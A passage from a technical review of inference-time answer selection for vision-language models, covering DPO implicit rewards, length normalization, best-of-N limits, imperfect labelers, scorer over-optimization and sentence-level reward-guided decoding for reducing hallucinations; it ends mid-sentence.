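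The system can therefore drop the constant, replace $\pi_r$ with the DPO-trained model $\pi_\theta$, and rank candidates by the implicit reward $\hat r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. The value of $\beta$ doesn't affect the order, since it scales every score equally. How well the ranking works depends on how close training brought $\pi_\theta$ to the optimum.

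The constant cancels only between answers to the same input. In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, because both imply the same preferences between answers to any one prompt. A system therefore can't use implicit rewards to compare answers about different images or to set a fixed cutoff below which it declines to answer.

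A language model computes the probability of an answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so the implicit reward is a sum over the $T$ tokens of the answer:

$$\hat r(y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. A term is positive if training made that token more likely at that point in the answer. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), which concerns text-only models, uses this sum in place of a separately trained reward model.

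The individual terms may also carry information. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) show that for an optimal model each term equals the token's reward plus the change in the expected value of the rest of the answer. A false word could therefore get a low score even though the training labels apply only to whole answers. They illustrated this with a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer. When they changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level job to a management job, the token scores changed mainly at those two errors. This is encouraging, but the evidence is a few text examples rather than a measured detection rate.

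### Correcting for length

Because the implicit reward is a sum, it depends on how many tokens the answer has. For a token drawn from the reference model, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues show that the expected log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \le 0.$$

If the reference model writes the candidates, each additional token lowers the sum on average, which favors short answers. Yu and colleagues cite this paper when they warn that DPO rewards can be biased toward shorter answers.

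The bias can also favor longer answers. If the trained model writes the candidates, as in self-feedback, the expected log-ratio per token is $+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is never negative, so the sum would tend to increase with length. Text from another model can push the sum in either direction, depending on whether it more closely resembles the reference model's output or the trained model's.

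Yu and colleagues correct for length by averaging the token scores instead of adding them up:

$$\bar r(y) = \frac{\beta}{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

This can reverse a ranking. Consider again the detailed description of a street market (candidate A) and the one that says only that there are people outdoors (candidate C). Suppose they have the following log-ratios, with $\beta = 0.1$:

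| Candidate | Tokens | Sum of log-ratios | Implicit reward | Divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | −4.0 | −0.40 | −0.005 |
| C | 8 | −0.8 | −0.08 | −0.010 |

The plain implicit reward ranks C first because A has ten times as many tokens, most of which lower its score a little. Dividing the reward by length puts A first because its tokens lost less probability on average during training.

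However, the constant $\beta \log Z(x)$ no longer cancels exactly after dividing by length. The full reward per token is $\big(\hat r(y) + \beta \log Z(x)\big)/T$, so the constant adds more per token to a short answer than to a long one. If $\beta \log Z(x)$ were 0.5 in the example, the full reward per token would be about 0.001 for A and 0.053 for C, and C would rank first again. Any constant above about 0.044 has this effect.

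Self-feedback in effect sets the constant to zero. This is a natural choice, since $Z(x)$ is exactly 1 when the reward is itself the scaled log-ratio of two models, but any other constant would fit the preference data equally well. DPO also trains the model on sums over tokens rather than averages, so dividing by length is a practical correction that doesn't follow from the theory. The correction matters least when the candidates have similar lengths.

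Yu and colleagues tested the correction by using the reward from their 12-billion-parameter model to choose the best of 64 answers by LLaVA 1.5 7B. The selected answers were on average 7.7 words shorter than ordinary samples without normalization and 3.9 words longer with it. The correction thus replaced a preference for short answers with a smaller preference for long ones. Because LLaVA wrote these answers, the results don't show the size or direction of the bias when the 12B model ranks its own.

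Longer answers also don't necessarily cover more of the image. In the caption test by Liu and colleagues described above, object recall fell by almost seven points while length hardly changed.

Averaging also reduces the penalty for an error in a long answer. Suppose the name of a false object has a log-ratio of −3 and every other token has a log-ratio of 0. The average is −0.15 if the answer has 20 tokens and −0.03 if it has 100. In this respect, the normalized reward resembles the proportion of rejected claims more than their number, although Yu and colleagues found that counts worked better than proportions for building training pairs. Adding neutral filler to an answer with a negative average also raises its score.

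### Ranking another model's answers

The scorer can be a different model from the one that wrote the candidates. Yu and colleagues used the 12B model's reward to rank answers by LLaVA 1.5 7B and Qwen-VL-Chat, and measured the share of selected answers on Object HalBench that had no false objects. Selection raised this share for both models. They plot the gains as curves but don't state their size in the text.

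They compared the reward with two baselines that rank answers by perplexity. Perplexity measures how improbable a model finds a text per token:

$$\mathrm{PPL}_\pi(y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T} \log \pi(y \mid x)\right).$$

One baseline used perplexity under the trained 12B model, and the other used perplexity under OmniLMM, the model from which its training started. The implicit reward did significantly better than both. This is informative because, with OmniLMM as the reference model, the normalized reward is just the difference between the two baselines on a log scale:

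$$\bar r(y) = \beta \big( \log \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{ref}}(y) - \log \mathrm{PPL}_{\theta}(y) \big).$$

The useful information was therefore in how training changed the answer's probability, rather than in its probability under either model alone. That makes sense for hallucinations that are plausible guesses. Both models may assign a high probability to a hallucinated couch in a living room, and a perplexity ranking would reward an answer for mentioning it. The log-ratio rewards the mention only if training made it more likely.

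Having a model other than the scorer write the candidates may help prevent reward hacking, where a search finds answers that score well because of flaws in the reward. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues suggest this on theoretical grounds when discussing V-STaR, a method for reasoning problems in which one model writes solutions and a DPO-trained model ranks them. When they instead searched for the summaries to which a DPO-trained model assigned the highest probability, a narrow search improved the summaries, but a wider one produced extremely long summaries of lower quality.

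The transfer test used new writers on a familiar task. RLAIF-V's training data include COCO images and description prompts from RLHF-V, and Object HalBench draws on the same two sources. The test therefore provides little evidence about unfamiliar images or questions. The baselines were also fairly weak. Running a claim check on the same candidates, or ranking them with a reward model trained on the same preference pairs, would give a more demanding comparison. It is also unclear when this kind of transfer is worthwhile in practice, since a developer who can run the 12B model could have it write the answer instead.

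### What remains of the claim checks

The implicit reward reflects the claim checks only through the training pairs. For each pair, DPO uses only which answer had fewer rejected claims, not how many fewer, so an answer with no rejected claims counts as preferred to the same degree whether the other had one or seven. Training also discards which claims the labeler rejected, so the model can learn which words were at fault only from patterns across many pairs.

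The system doesn't check a candidate's claims one by one at inference. If the model misidentifies an unusual object in a photograph, the system won't run a separate query about that object, as claim verification would. Users also can't look up a rejected claim to see why a candidate lost. Token scores might point to suspicious words, but a low score could reflect unusual phrasing rather than a false statement.

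This approach may be less sensitive to the labeler's random errors than running the labeler on each candidate. Those errors tend to average out over thousands of training pairs, whereas a single one can decide which of 16 candidates scores highest in a claim check. Systematic errors remain, however. If the labeler regularly rejects true claims about small background objects, training will teach the model to avoid such claims, and the implicit reward will penalize candidates that include them. The 12B model is especially exposed to this problem because OmniLMM was both its starting point and its labeler.

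The reward can also reflect any other difference between preferred and rejected answers. Yu and colleagues tried to limit such differences by sampling all answers to a prompt from the same model with the same settings, so that their style would be similar. To test this, they built pairs from the prompts in the RLHF-V dataset, then replaced the preferred answers with human-annotated ones. The human-annotated answers were better, but the share of responses with false objects on Object HalBench rose from 10.1% to 25.7%. Yu and colleagues suspect that the model learned superficial patterns that distinguished the human-annotated text from its own.

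Sampling both answers in a pair from one model can't remove every difference between them. Claim scores tend to favor cautious answers, and balancing the average length of the pairs doesn't fully prevent this, because answers of equal length can still differ in how much they say about the image. A reward trained on such pairs could therefore favor vague answers.

RLAIF-V trains in four rounds, and each round builds new preference pairs by sampling answers from the latest model and checking their claims. If each round uses the previous model as its reference, the log-ratio between the final and original models is the sum of the log-ratios from all four rounds, because the intermediate models cancel. The final score would then combine what the model learned from all four sets of pairs, including early ones about errors it no longer makes.

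### Does the reward depend on the image?

An implicit reward can order its training pairs correctly without using the image much if the text alone shows which answer is preferred. To test for this, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, used DPO to train two versions of Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small vision-language model, on 10,000 preference pairs, one with the images and one with all images removed from the preference data. The two versions scored about the same on MMHal-Bench, and the one trained without images may have been slightly better.

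This is a serious concern for selection, because a scorer that has learned only which answers sound reliable can't identify which of two equally plausible answers fits the photograph. But the result may not fully apply to RLAIF-V. Bunny's training pairs came from Silkie, a dataset of answers by 12 models, whose styles may indicate which answer is better. Each RLAIF-V pair comes from a single model, so style is a weaker clue. DPO also barely changed Bunny's hallucination rate on Object HalBench (43.0% before and 44.3% after), while RLAIF-V's training reduced hallucinations substantially.

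A model could learn to hallucinate less without relying more on the image, for example by rarely mentioning objects that are often hallucinated. Scoring the same candidates again with an unrelated image could test whether the implicit reward has this problem. If the ranking stayed the same, the reward would depend mainly on the text. Yu and colleagues do not report such a test.

To make training depend on the image, Wang, Zhou and colleagues added a loss that compares two images for the same answer. One is the original image $m_w$, and the other, $m_l$, is a randomly cropped version that has lost some of the visual information. With $q$ as the question and $y_w$ as the preferred answer, the loss is

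$$-\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_w, q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m_w, q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_l, q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m_l, q)} \right).$$

Because the text is identical on both sides, the model can reduce this loss only by responding to the image. Another term pushes the implicit reward of preferred answers above zero. Ordinary DPO doesn't ensure this, and often makes preferred answers less likely while making rejected ones even less likely.

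With both additions, Bunny's response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell to 27.0%, compared with 40.3% without the image comparison. On MMHal-Bench, ratings improved most for questions with a false premise about the image, rising from an average of 1.50 with ordinary DPO to 4.17. Coverage fell somewhat on AMBER, where Bunny mentioned 67.4% of the annotated objects, compared with 74.1% after ordinary DPO.

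These results concern the answers the trained models write. Wang, Zhou and colleagues did not use the models' implicit rewards to rank candidates, although a reward trained this way seems better suited to the task. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes several later methods that also keep the answer fixed and vary the image. *Same Semantics, Different Paths* (2026) still calls the imbalance between text and images a central challenge for this kind of training.

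### How well implicit rewards generalize

The same preference pairs can instead be used to train an explicit reward model, which outputs a score directly. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared how often each type of reward ranked the preferred answer above the rejected one, using text-only models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters.

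The explicit reward model and the implicit reward were about equally good on new examples from the training dataset, where the explicit model won 52% of the comparisons. On other datasets, it won over 90% of them. The implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most.

One of Lin and colleagues' tests resembles RLAIF-V's transfer test. They trained both kinds of reward on UltraFeedback, a collection of chat preferences, then tested them on answers that a different model, Llama 3 8B, wrote to the same prompts. The implicit reward again did worse. Yu and colleagues found that the 12B model's reward improves other models' answers, but Lin and colleagues' result suggests that an explicit reward model might have improved them more.

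*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. An explicit reward model computes its score from the model's internal representation of the whole answer, which tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of specific tokens, so training that raises the reward of one answer can leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it. For example, a model that has learned to penalize a false "couch" might not penalize a false "sofa".

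A simple experiment demonstrated this, using preferred answers that agreed with a statement and rejected answers that disagreed. Explicit reward models and implicit rewards both learned to rank the original answers perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time, far below chance.

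This was an extreme case, with only four preferred and four rejected answers in training. The gap was smaller when they trained six models of up to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback:

| Test answers | Explicit reward accuracy | Implicit reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New examples from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same examples, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

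The implicit reward did better on mathematics and code, so it doesn't always generalize worse. The gap on new UltraFeedback examples is also much larger than the one Lin and colleagues found, which suggests that its size depends on the models and training settings.

Razin and colleagues also tested whether implicit rewards do worse because the same model has to both write and judge answers. They trained models to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit reward identified the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, although the model couldn't produce any correct routes itself. A model's inability to produce good answers therefore doesn't rule out its use as a scorer, but best-of-N selection still needs at least one good candidate.

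All of these comparisons use text only. The *mDPO* experiments include images but don't compare implicit with explicit rewards, so they don't show which would rank answers about a photograph better. Self-feedback may suffer less from changes in wording than the text results suggest, because the candidates come from the trained model and probably resemble the answers in its last round of training. Answers by other models are more likely to use different words for the same objects. The text experiments also don't test the effect of photographs unlike those in the training data.

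## How the gain depends on the number of candidates and the accuracy of the scorer

Best-of-N selection can fail because no candidate is good, or because the scorer ranks a bad candidate above a good one. Sampling more candidates makes the first failure less likely but can make the second more likely.

### The chance that the pool contains a clean answer

Call an answer clean if it has no hallucinations, and let $p$ be the probability that a single sample for a given image and prompt is clean. If the system draws its $N$ candidates independently, they all contain a hallucination with probability $(1-p)^N$, so

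$$P(\text{at least one clean candidate}) = 1 - (1-p)^N.$$

The average of this over all prompts is the pool ceiling, which no selector can exceed.

The ceiling rises quickly if every prompt is about equally hard, and much more slowly if some prompts are very hard. Suppose that half of the prompts have $p = 0.9$ and the other half have $p = 0.01$. A single sample then hallucinates 54.5% of the time on average, the same as if every prompt had $p = 0.455$. With a perfect scorer, the hallucination rates after selection are:

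| Candidates | Every prompt has $p = 0.455$ | Half have $p = 0.9$, half $p = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| 2 | 29.7% | 49.5% |
| 4 | 8.8% | 48.0% |
| 16 | below 0.1% | 42.6% |
| 32 | below 0.1% | 36.2% |
| 64 | below 0.1% | 26.3% |

In the mixed case, two candidates are enough for nearly all the easy prompts, and additional candidates slowly improve results on the hard ones. A hard prompt needs 69 candidates for an even chance of a clean answer and about 300 for a 95% chance. A model's average hallucination rate is therefore a poor guide to how much selection can help. Because $(1-p)^N$ is convex in $p$, a calculation from the average overstates the benefit whenever prompts differ in difficulty.

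Prompts differ widely in practice, at least in mathematics. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 solutions per problem from text-only models and found many problems whose correct solutions were rare. As *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out, a majority vote misses such solutions, but a strong scorer can pick them out.

Long descriptions have a low $p$ because they make many claims. If each claim is true with 95% probability, independently of the others, a description with 20 claims is clean 36% of the time and one with 60 claims only 5% of the time. When no candidate is clean, a selector can still help by returning the one with the fewest errors, but the ceiling on clean answers doesn't include this gain.

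### How far selection moves the output

Selection changes which answers users see, and the size of this change has a simple limit. Let $u$ be the share of the model's own answers that score below a given answer. For a single sample, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of $N$ samples it has density $N u^{N-1}$, so selection makes the very best answers $N$ times as likely and answers in the middle of the ranking much less likely. The KL divergence from the original model is the average logarithm of this factor:

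$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\!\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\, du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that this formula is an upper bound on the divergence, although many papers treat it as exact. They also proved that the selected answer beats a fresh single sample at most $N/(N+1)$ of the time, even when the scorer itself is the judge.

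| Candidates | Upper bound on divergence (nats) | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 32 | 2.50 | 97.0% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |

The true divergence can be far below the bound. In an example by Beirami and colleagues, a model has two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Selection can at most return the good answer every time, so the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, however many candidates the system draws. The same limit applies when half of all answers tie for the top claim score, if the system breaks ties at random.

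The bound is nearly exact when scores don't tie and the system is unlikely to draw the same answer twice. If no answer has a probability above $\delta$, the gap is at most $2N(N-1)\delta$. For a long description whose most likely wording has a probability of one in a million, the gap is less than 0.01 nats at $N = 64$.

Selection is also closely linked to preference training. The ideal result of preference training is the model $\pi_r$ described earlier, which multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Soft best-of-N picks candidate $y_i$ with probability proportional to $e^{s(y_i)/\tau}$ instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. A very small $\tau$ gives ordinary best-of-N. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*, show that if the score equals the reward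 and $\tau = \beta$, the output of soft best-of-N approaches $\pi_r$ as $N$ grows.

However, $N$ may have to be very large. Suppose a hard prompt has $p = 0.01$, the reward is the claim score with $\beta = 0.1$, and every answer that isn't clean has exactly one rejected claim. The ideal model multiplies the odds of a clean answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so 99.6% of its answers are clean. With 32 candidates, even a perfect selector finds a clean answer only 27.5% of the time. Training could therefore, in principle, help most on hard prompts, where selection helps least. But real training only approximates the ideal model, and it has to generalize from other images.

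### False statements that the labeler accepts

All of this assumes a perfect scorer. Suppose instead that a model mentions a nonexistent couch in 60% of its descriptions of a living room, and that the labeler always accepts the couch. Independently of the couch, half of the descriptions contain some other error, which the labeler always catches. A single sample has no errors 20% of the time.

The table gives the share of selected descriptions that contain a hallucination. The last column uses a score that also adds a point for each accepted claim and deducts more than one point for each rejected claim. The descriptions are otherwise equally detailed, so mentioning the couch earns an extra point.

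| Candidates | Perfect labeler | Labeler misses the couch, count score | Labeler misses the couch, credit for accepted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 64.0% | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| 4 | 41.0% | 62.5% | 82.2% |
| 16 | 2.8% | 60.0% | 99.7% |
| 64 | below 0.1% | 60.0% | 100.0% |

With the count score, selection removes the other errors but not the couch, which appears in 60% of the selected descriptions at any $N$. With credit for accepted claims, selection helps slightly at $N = 2$ and then makes the answers worse, because a larger pool is more likely to include a description with the couch and no other error.

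There is a general formula for the limit when each check simply accepts or rejects an answer. Let $T$ be the probability that the labeler accepts a clean answer and $F$ the probability that it accepts one with a hallucination. If the system picks at random among accepted candidates, then as $N$ grows the share of clean answers approaches

$$\frac{pT}{pT + (1-p)F}.$$

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) derives this ceiling. It is lowest for hard prompts, where most of the answers the labeler accepts are not clean. If the labeler accepts every clean answer and 5% of the others, the ceiling is 99.4% for a prompt with $p = 0.9$ but 16.8% for one with $p = 0.01$. So in the earlier example with half of each, the hallucination rate can never fall below about 42%, while with a perfect labeler it would eventually reach zero.

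*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this pattern in code that had to pass human-written tests. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and programs that passed on the remaining, harder tasks were more likely to have hidden bugs. When the researchers penalized these buggy programs, extra attempts soon did more harm than good.

Repeating a check doesn't necessarily help. In an example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, the labeler has a 75% chance of accepting a wrong answer on each check for 60% of wrong answers, and a 5% chance for the rest. A single check accepts 47% of wrong answers on average. A majority vote over very many checks accepts all of the first group and none of the second, or 60% of wrong answers. If 40% of all answers are correct, and the labeler always accepts 90% of these and always rejects the other 10%, replacing a single check with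 the majority vote lowers the accuracy ceiling from 56.1% to 50.0%.

Averaging several checks helps more when they make different mistakes. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *When to Rethink* that averaging $K$ checks with error variance $\sigma^2$ and error correlation $\rho$ gives a variance of at most $\sigma^2\big(\rho + (1-\rho)/K\big)$. With $\rho = 0.5$, five checks reduce the variance by 40%, and no number of checks can reduce it by more than half. The result assumes that the checks are right on average, which they are not for a couch that the labeler always accepts.

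### Over-optimizing an imperfect score

The rise in hallucinations in the last column of the couch table is an example of over-optimization. An answer can have a high score because it is good or because the scorer overrates it, and a larger pool is more likely to include a badly overrated answer. If the scorer badly overrates one answer in 1,000, at least one such answer appears in 1.6% of pools of 16, 6.2% of pools of 64 and 63% of pools of 1,000.

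Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, made this precise. They compare the true quality of the selected answer with that of some better model $\pi^*$. Provided $N$ is large enough, and up to a constant factor, the expected shortfall is at most

$$R_{\max}\,\frac{C \log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

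$R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, and $\varepsilon$ is the scorer's root-mean-square error on the original model's ordinary answers. $C$ is large if the original model rarely produces the answers that $\pi^*$ gives. The first term falls as $N$ grows because the pool is more likely to contain a good answer, and the second rises because the scorer has more chances to make an error. The best $N$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$ apart from a logarithmic factor, so it is about four times as large for a scorer with one-eighth of the error. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss does grow as the second term predicts, so the term is not just an artifact of the proof.

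They also observed the effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy first rose with $N$ and then fell, while the reward model's scores for the selected answers stayed high. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall on GSM8K.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, find that, judged by pairwise comparisons, best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. They measure success by how often the selected answer beats another one, and scorer error by how often the scorer orders two ordinary answers wrongly. Their result is more favorable than that of Huang and colleagues, who concluded that best-of-N can fall short of what is possible even with the best choice of $N$. It may also be more relevant here, because people usually judge descriptions by comparing them.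 But too large an $N$ still does harm, because the loss from scorer error can grow in proportion to $N$.

Better scorers delay the decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used one reward model as the "gold" standard of quality and trained smaller ones to imitate it. The gold-reward curves changed so smoothly with the size of the imitating model that the researchers could predict the curves' peaks.

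Training the scorer on more data also increases the gain, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained scorers on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found that the largest gain in gold reward from selection fits $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. A 500-fold increase in data over that range raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

Other remedies change how the system uses the scores:

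- Sriraman and Block pick at random among the top $N/M$ candidates, where $M$ is a fixed number. With $N = 64$ and $M = 16$, that means the top four. The result is similar to best-of-16, but the guarantee doesn't weaken as $N$ grows.
- Huang and colleagues choose answers at random with a probability that rises with the score above a threshold, and limit how much more likely any answer can become. Accuracy on GSM8K then levels off instead of falling.
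- *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces HedgeTune, an algorithm that looks for the pool size or degree of softness at which true quality peaks.

Softer selection has modestly improved models that control robots from camera images. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the robot completed 43.8% of tasks safely without selection. Moderately soft selection from 75 candidate actions raised this by 8 to 9 percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of the gain. No setting gave both the most safe completions and the fewest rule violations under every type of scorer error.

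None of these selection rules would remove the couch, because they limit the harm from rare answers with inflated scores, and the couch is common in the original model's answers. Picking at random among the top candidates under the count score would still return a description with the couch 60% of the time. Correcting such an error requires a labeler that detects it.

For descriptions and other open answers about images, a bad scorer can make results worse with as few as 16 candidates. Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *VL-GENRM*, tested several scorers on LLaVA-Wild, a benchmark of open questions about images. An ordinary reward model raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's result by 2 points but lowered InternVL2.5-4B's by 2.7 and LLaVA-NeXT-8B's by 4.7. Their own scorer, which writes a critique before its verdict, improved all three by 0.5 to 1.5 points. These gains are small given that, on a separate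 test of hallucinations, it picked the better of two answers 82.4% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the ordinary reward model.

### Can vision-language models check their own answers?

In *Aha Moment Revisited*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) had five models judge their own answers, which avoids the need for a second model. Each model, trained by reinforcement learning to reason about images, answered a question several times, then saw all its answers in one prompt and chose the best. The researchers compared this with majority voting over the final answers on 754 geometry questions from GeoQA and 1,000 questions from MathVista, which covers mathematics with diagrams and photographs. The table gives accuracy in percent with eight candidates.

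| Model | GeoQA: majority vote | GeoQA: own choice with / without image | MathVista: majority vote | MathVista: own choice with / without image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-VL-2B | 35.1 | 31.2 / 30.2 | 56.4 | 41.5 / 42.0 |
| R1-VL-7B | 46.9 | 45.8 / 46.2 | 66.0 | 61.1 / 63.6 |
| VLAA-Thinker-3B | 48.3 | 23.5 / 28.0 | 65.6 | 48.4 / 45.1 |
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 57.7 | 52.3 / 52.9 | 74.0 | 70.5 / 66.2 |
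| VL-Rethinker-7B | 62.1 | 58.9 / 58.9 | 75.6 | 73.9 / 71.4 |

Majority voting won every comparison in the table and, with four candidates, all but one. It lost that one by 0.3 points, when R1-VL-7B was given the image while choosing among its GeoQA answers. The worst case was VLAA-Thinker-3B, whose accuracy on GeoQA fell from 44.2% with a single answer to 27.5% when choosing from four and 23.5% when choosing from eight. Wu and colleagues suggest that the VLAA models tended to solve the problem again instead of judging the answers, so they may have failed partly because they didn't follow the instructions.

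Wu and colleagues' results also show that having the image made no consistent difference to how accurately the models judged. Across both datasets and both pool sizes, accuracy was higher with the image in nine comparisons, lower in ten, and tied in one. This is a weaker claim than their conclusion that the models judge better without the image, but it is still a bad sign for a scorer that should be checking answers against the image.

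A separate, stronger judge generally does better. *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (Ahmadpour, Meighani et al., 2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images. Accuracy was 38.1% with one reasoned answer. When choosing among several answers, it was 42.4% using the model's own confidence, 45.2% using majority voting and 47.1% using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge. However, for Mulberry, another of the three open models tested, majority voting did better than the outside judge.

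Zhu and colleagues varied the strength of the judge more systematically. A judge from the InternVL3 family accepted or rejected each answer by Qwen2.5-VL, which tried again after a rejection. Accuracy generally rose as the judge grew from 2 to 38 billion parameters. When Qwen2.5-VL-3B judged its own answers, accuracy on general image questions ranged from 47.2% to 52.4%, depending only on the wording of the verification prompt. Having the model write and answer its own verification questions first didn't help, and accuracy fell as the number of questions rose from one to three.

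These are mostly reasoning tasks, and selection seems to help less when the hard part is perceiving the image. Ahmadpour and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 162 questions from MMBench, which mainly tests perception. The model got 132 right with a single answer, 129 with best-of-N and 140 with majority voting. They argue that if the model misperceives the image, voting over several lines of reasoning from that perception can't correct the error.

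Self-checking can still work when the question is narrow. It did in the caption test by Liu and colleagues, where each model checked its own captions for objects that weren't in the picture. Naming what is in a picture is probably much easier for these models than comparing eight geometry solutions.

### Selecting answers that stay the same when the image changes

Another method chooses the answer that the model keeps giving when the image changes slightly. An answer based on the image should survive these changes, even where a guess based on the question's wording might not. Zheng and Kurban (2026) tested this in *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* by cropping images, masking parts of the background or adjusting the brightness. They added each answer's votes on the original image to its weighted support on the altered ones.

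On TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, the method's whole gain of 31.8 points over majority voting came from using short direct answers, and none of it came from altering the images. Accuracy with Qwen2.5-VL-7B was 86.2%, compared with 54.4% for majority voting, but the majority vote used only answers with written-out reasoning, while the samples from altered images were short direct answers. When Zheng and Kurban instead added the same number of short answers about the original image and took a majority vote over all the answers, accuracy was 87.6%.

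The method had no reliable advantage on the other three benchmarks either, including ViLP, whose questions are designed so that guessing without the image gives the wrong answer. The model's support for an answer fell when a crop removed the relevant part of the image, so the signal depended partly on the image, but it didn't identify the questions on which the method would beat the control. More generally, a selection method can look good if its baseline samples answers in a worse format.

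### Why majority voting doesn't carry over to long descriptions

Majority voting beats self-verification in many of these tests, but it works by counting identical answers. This suits short answers such as "42" or "option B". Long descriptions almost never match word for word, so each would get one vote.

A system could instead vote on each claim and keep those that appear in most of the descriptions. But these claims may not match any one candidate, so the system would have to write a new description, which carries the same risk of new errors as merging captions.

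Voting on claims also amplifies frequent errors. If each description has a 60% chance of mentioning the nonexistent couch, a majority will mention it 79% of the time with 15 descriptions and 98% of the time with 101. A small but real object that only one description in five mentions would almost never get a majority.

The same problem affects short answers. In one ViLP example from Zheng and Kurban, the question includes the statement that a seed grows into a tree, and the correct answer from the image is "leaf". The model answered "seed" five times and "leaf" three times, so the majority answer was wrong even though the right answer was among the eight candidates.

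## Selecting sentence by sentence during generation

In reward-guided decoding, a system samples several versions of the next sentence, keeps the one with the highest score and continues from there, rather than waiting to choose among complete answers. The final answer can combine good sentences that don't all appear in any single complete candidate.

If a description has six sentences and each has an independent 60% chance of being free of hallucinations, the whole description is clean only 4.7% of the time. With a perfect scorer, choosing among five complete descriptions gives a clean one 21% of the time, and choosing among 30 does so 76% of the time. Choosing among five versions of each sentence in turn gives a clean description 94% of the time, and the model writes no more text than it would for five complete descriptions.

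In a real description, however, later sentences depend on earlier ones. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (Mañas, D'Oro et al., 2025) includes a photograph of an otter that LLaVA 1.5 calls a brown bear in its first sentence and a bear in two later ones. If a scorer misses such an error in the first sentence, every later candidate continues from it. A system that selects sentence by sentence has by then discarded the other openings, whereas one that ranks complete captions could still choose a caption that begins differently.

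An accurate sentence can still be a poor choice if it makes a later error more likely. Suppose an image shows a living room without a couch. The model mentions a couch in 60% of its next sentences after "This is a cozy living room", but in only 20% after "A woman is reading by the window". Both openings are accurate, and nothing in them shows that the second is safer. A good scorer can usually avoid the error even after the first opening, because all five candidates for the next sentence mention a couch only 8% of the time. This doesn't help if the scorer always accepts the couch, since it then can't filter out the candidates that mention one.

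### Two scores for each sentence

Multimodal reward-guided decoding (MRGD), a method from Mañas and colleagues, combines a score for avoiding hallucinated objects with a score for mentioning real ones.

The first score, $r_{\text{hal}}$, comes from a reward model. Its base is PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, to which the researchers added a layer that outputs a single number. They trained it on about 30,600 preference pairs from four public datasets, including the human comparisons by Sun and colleagues and the human corrections from RLHF-V. With $y^+$ as the preferred answer and $y^-$ as the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

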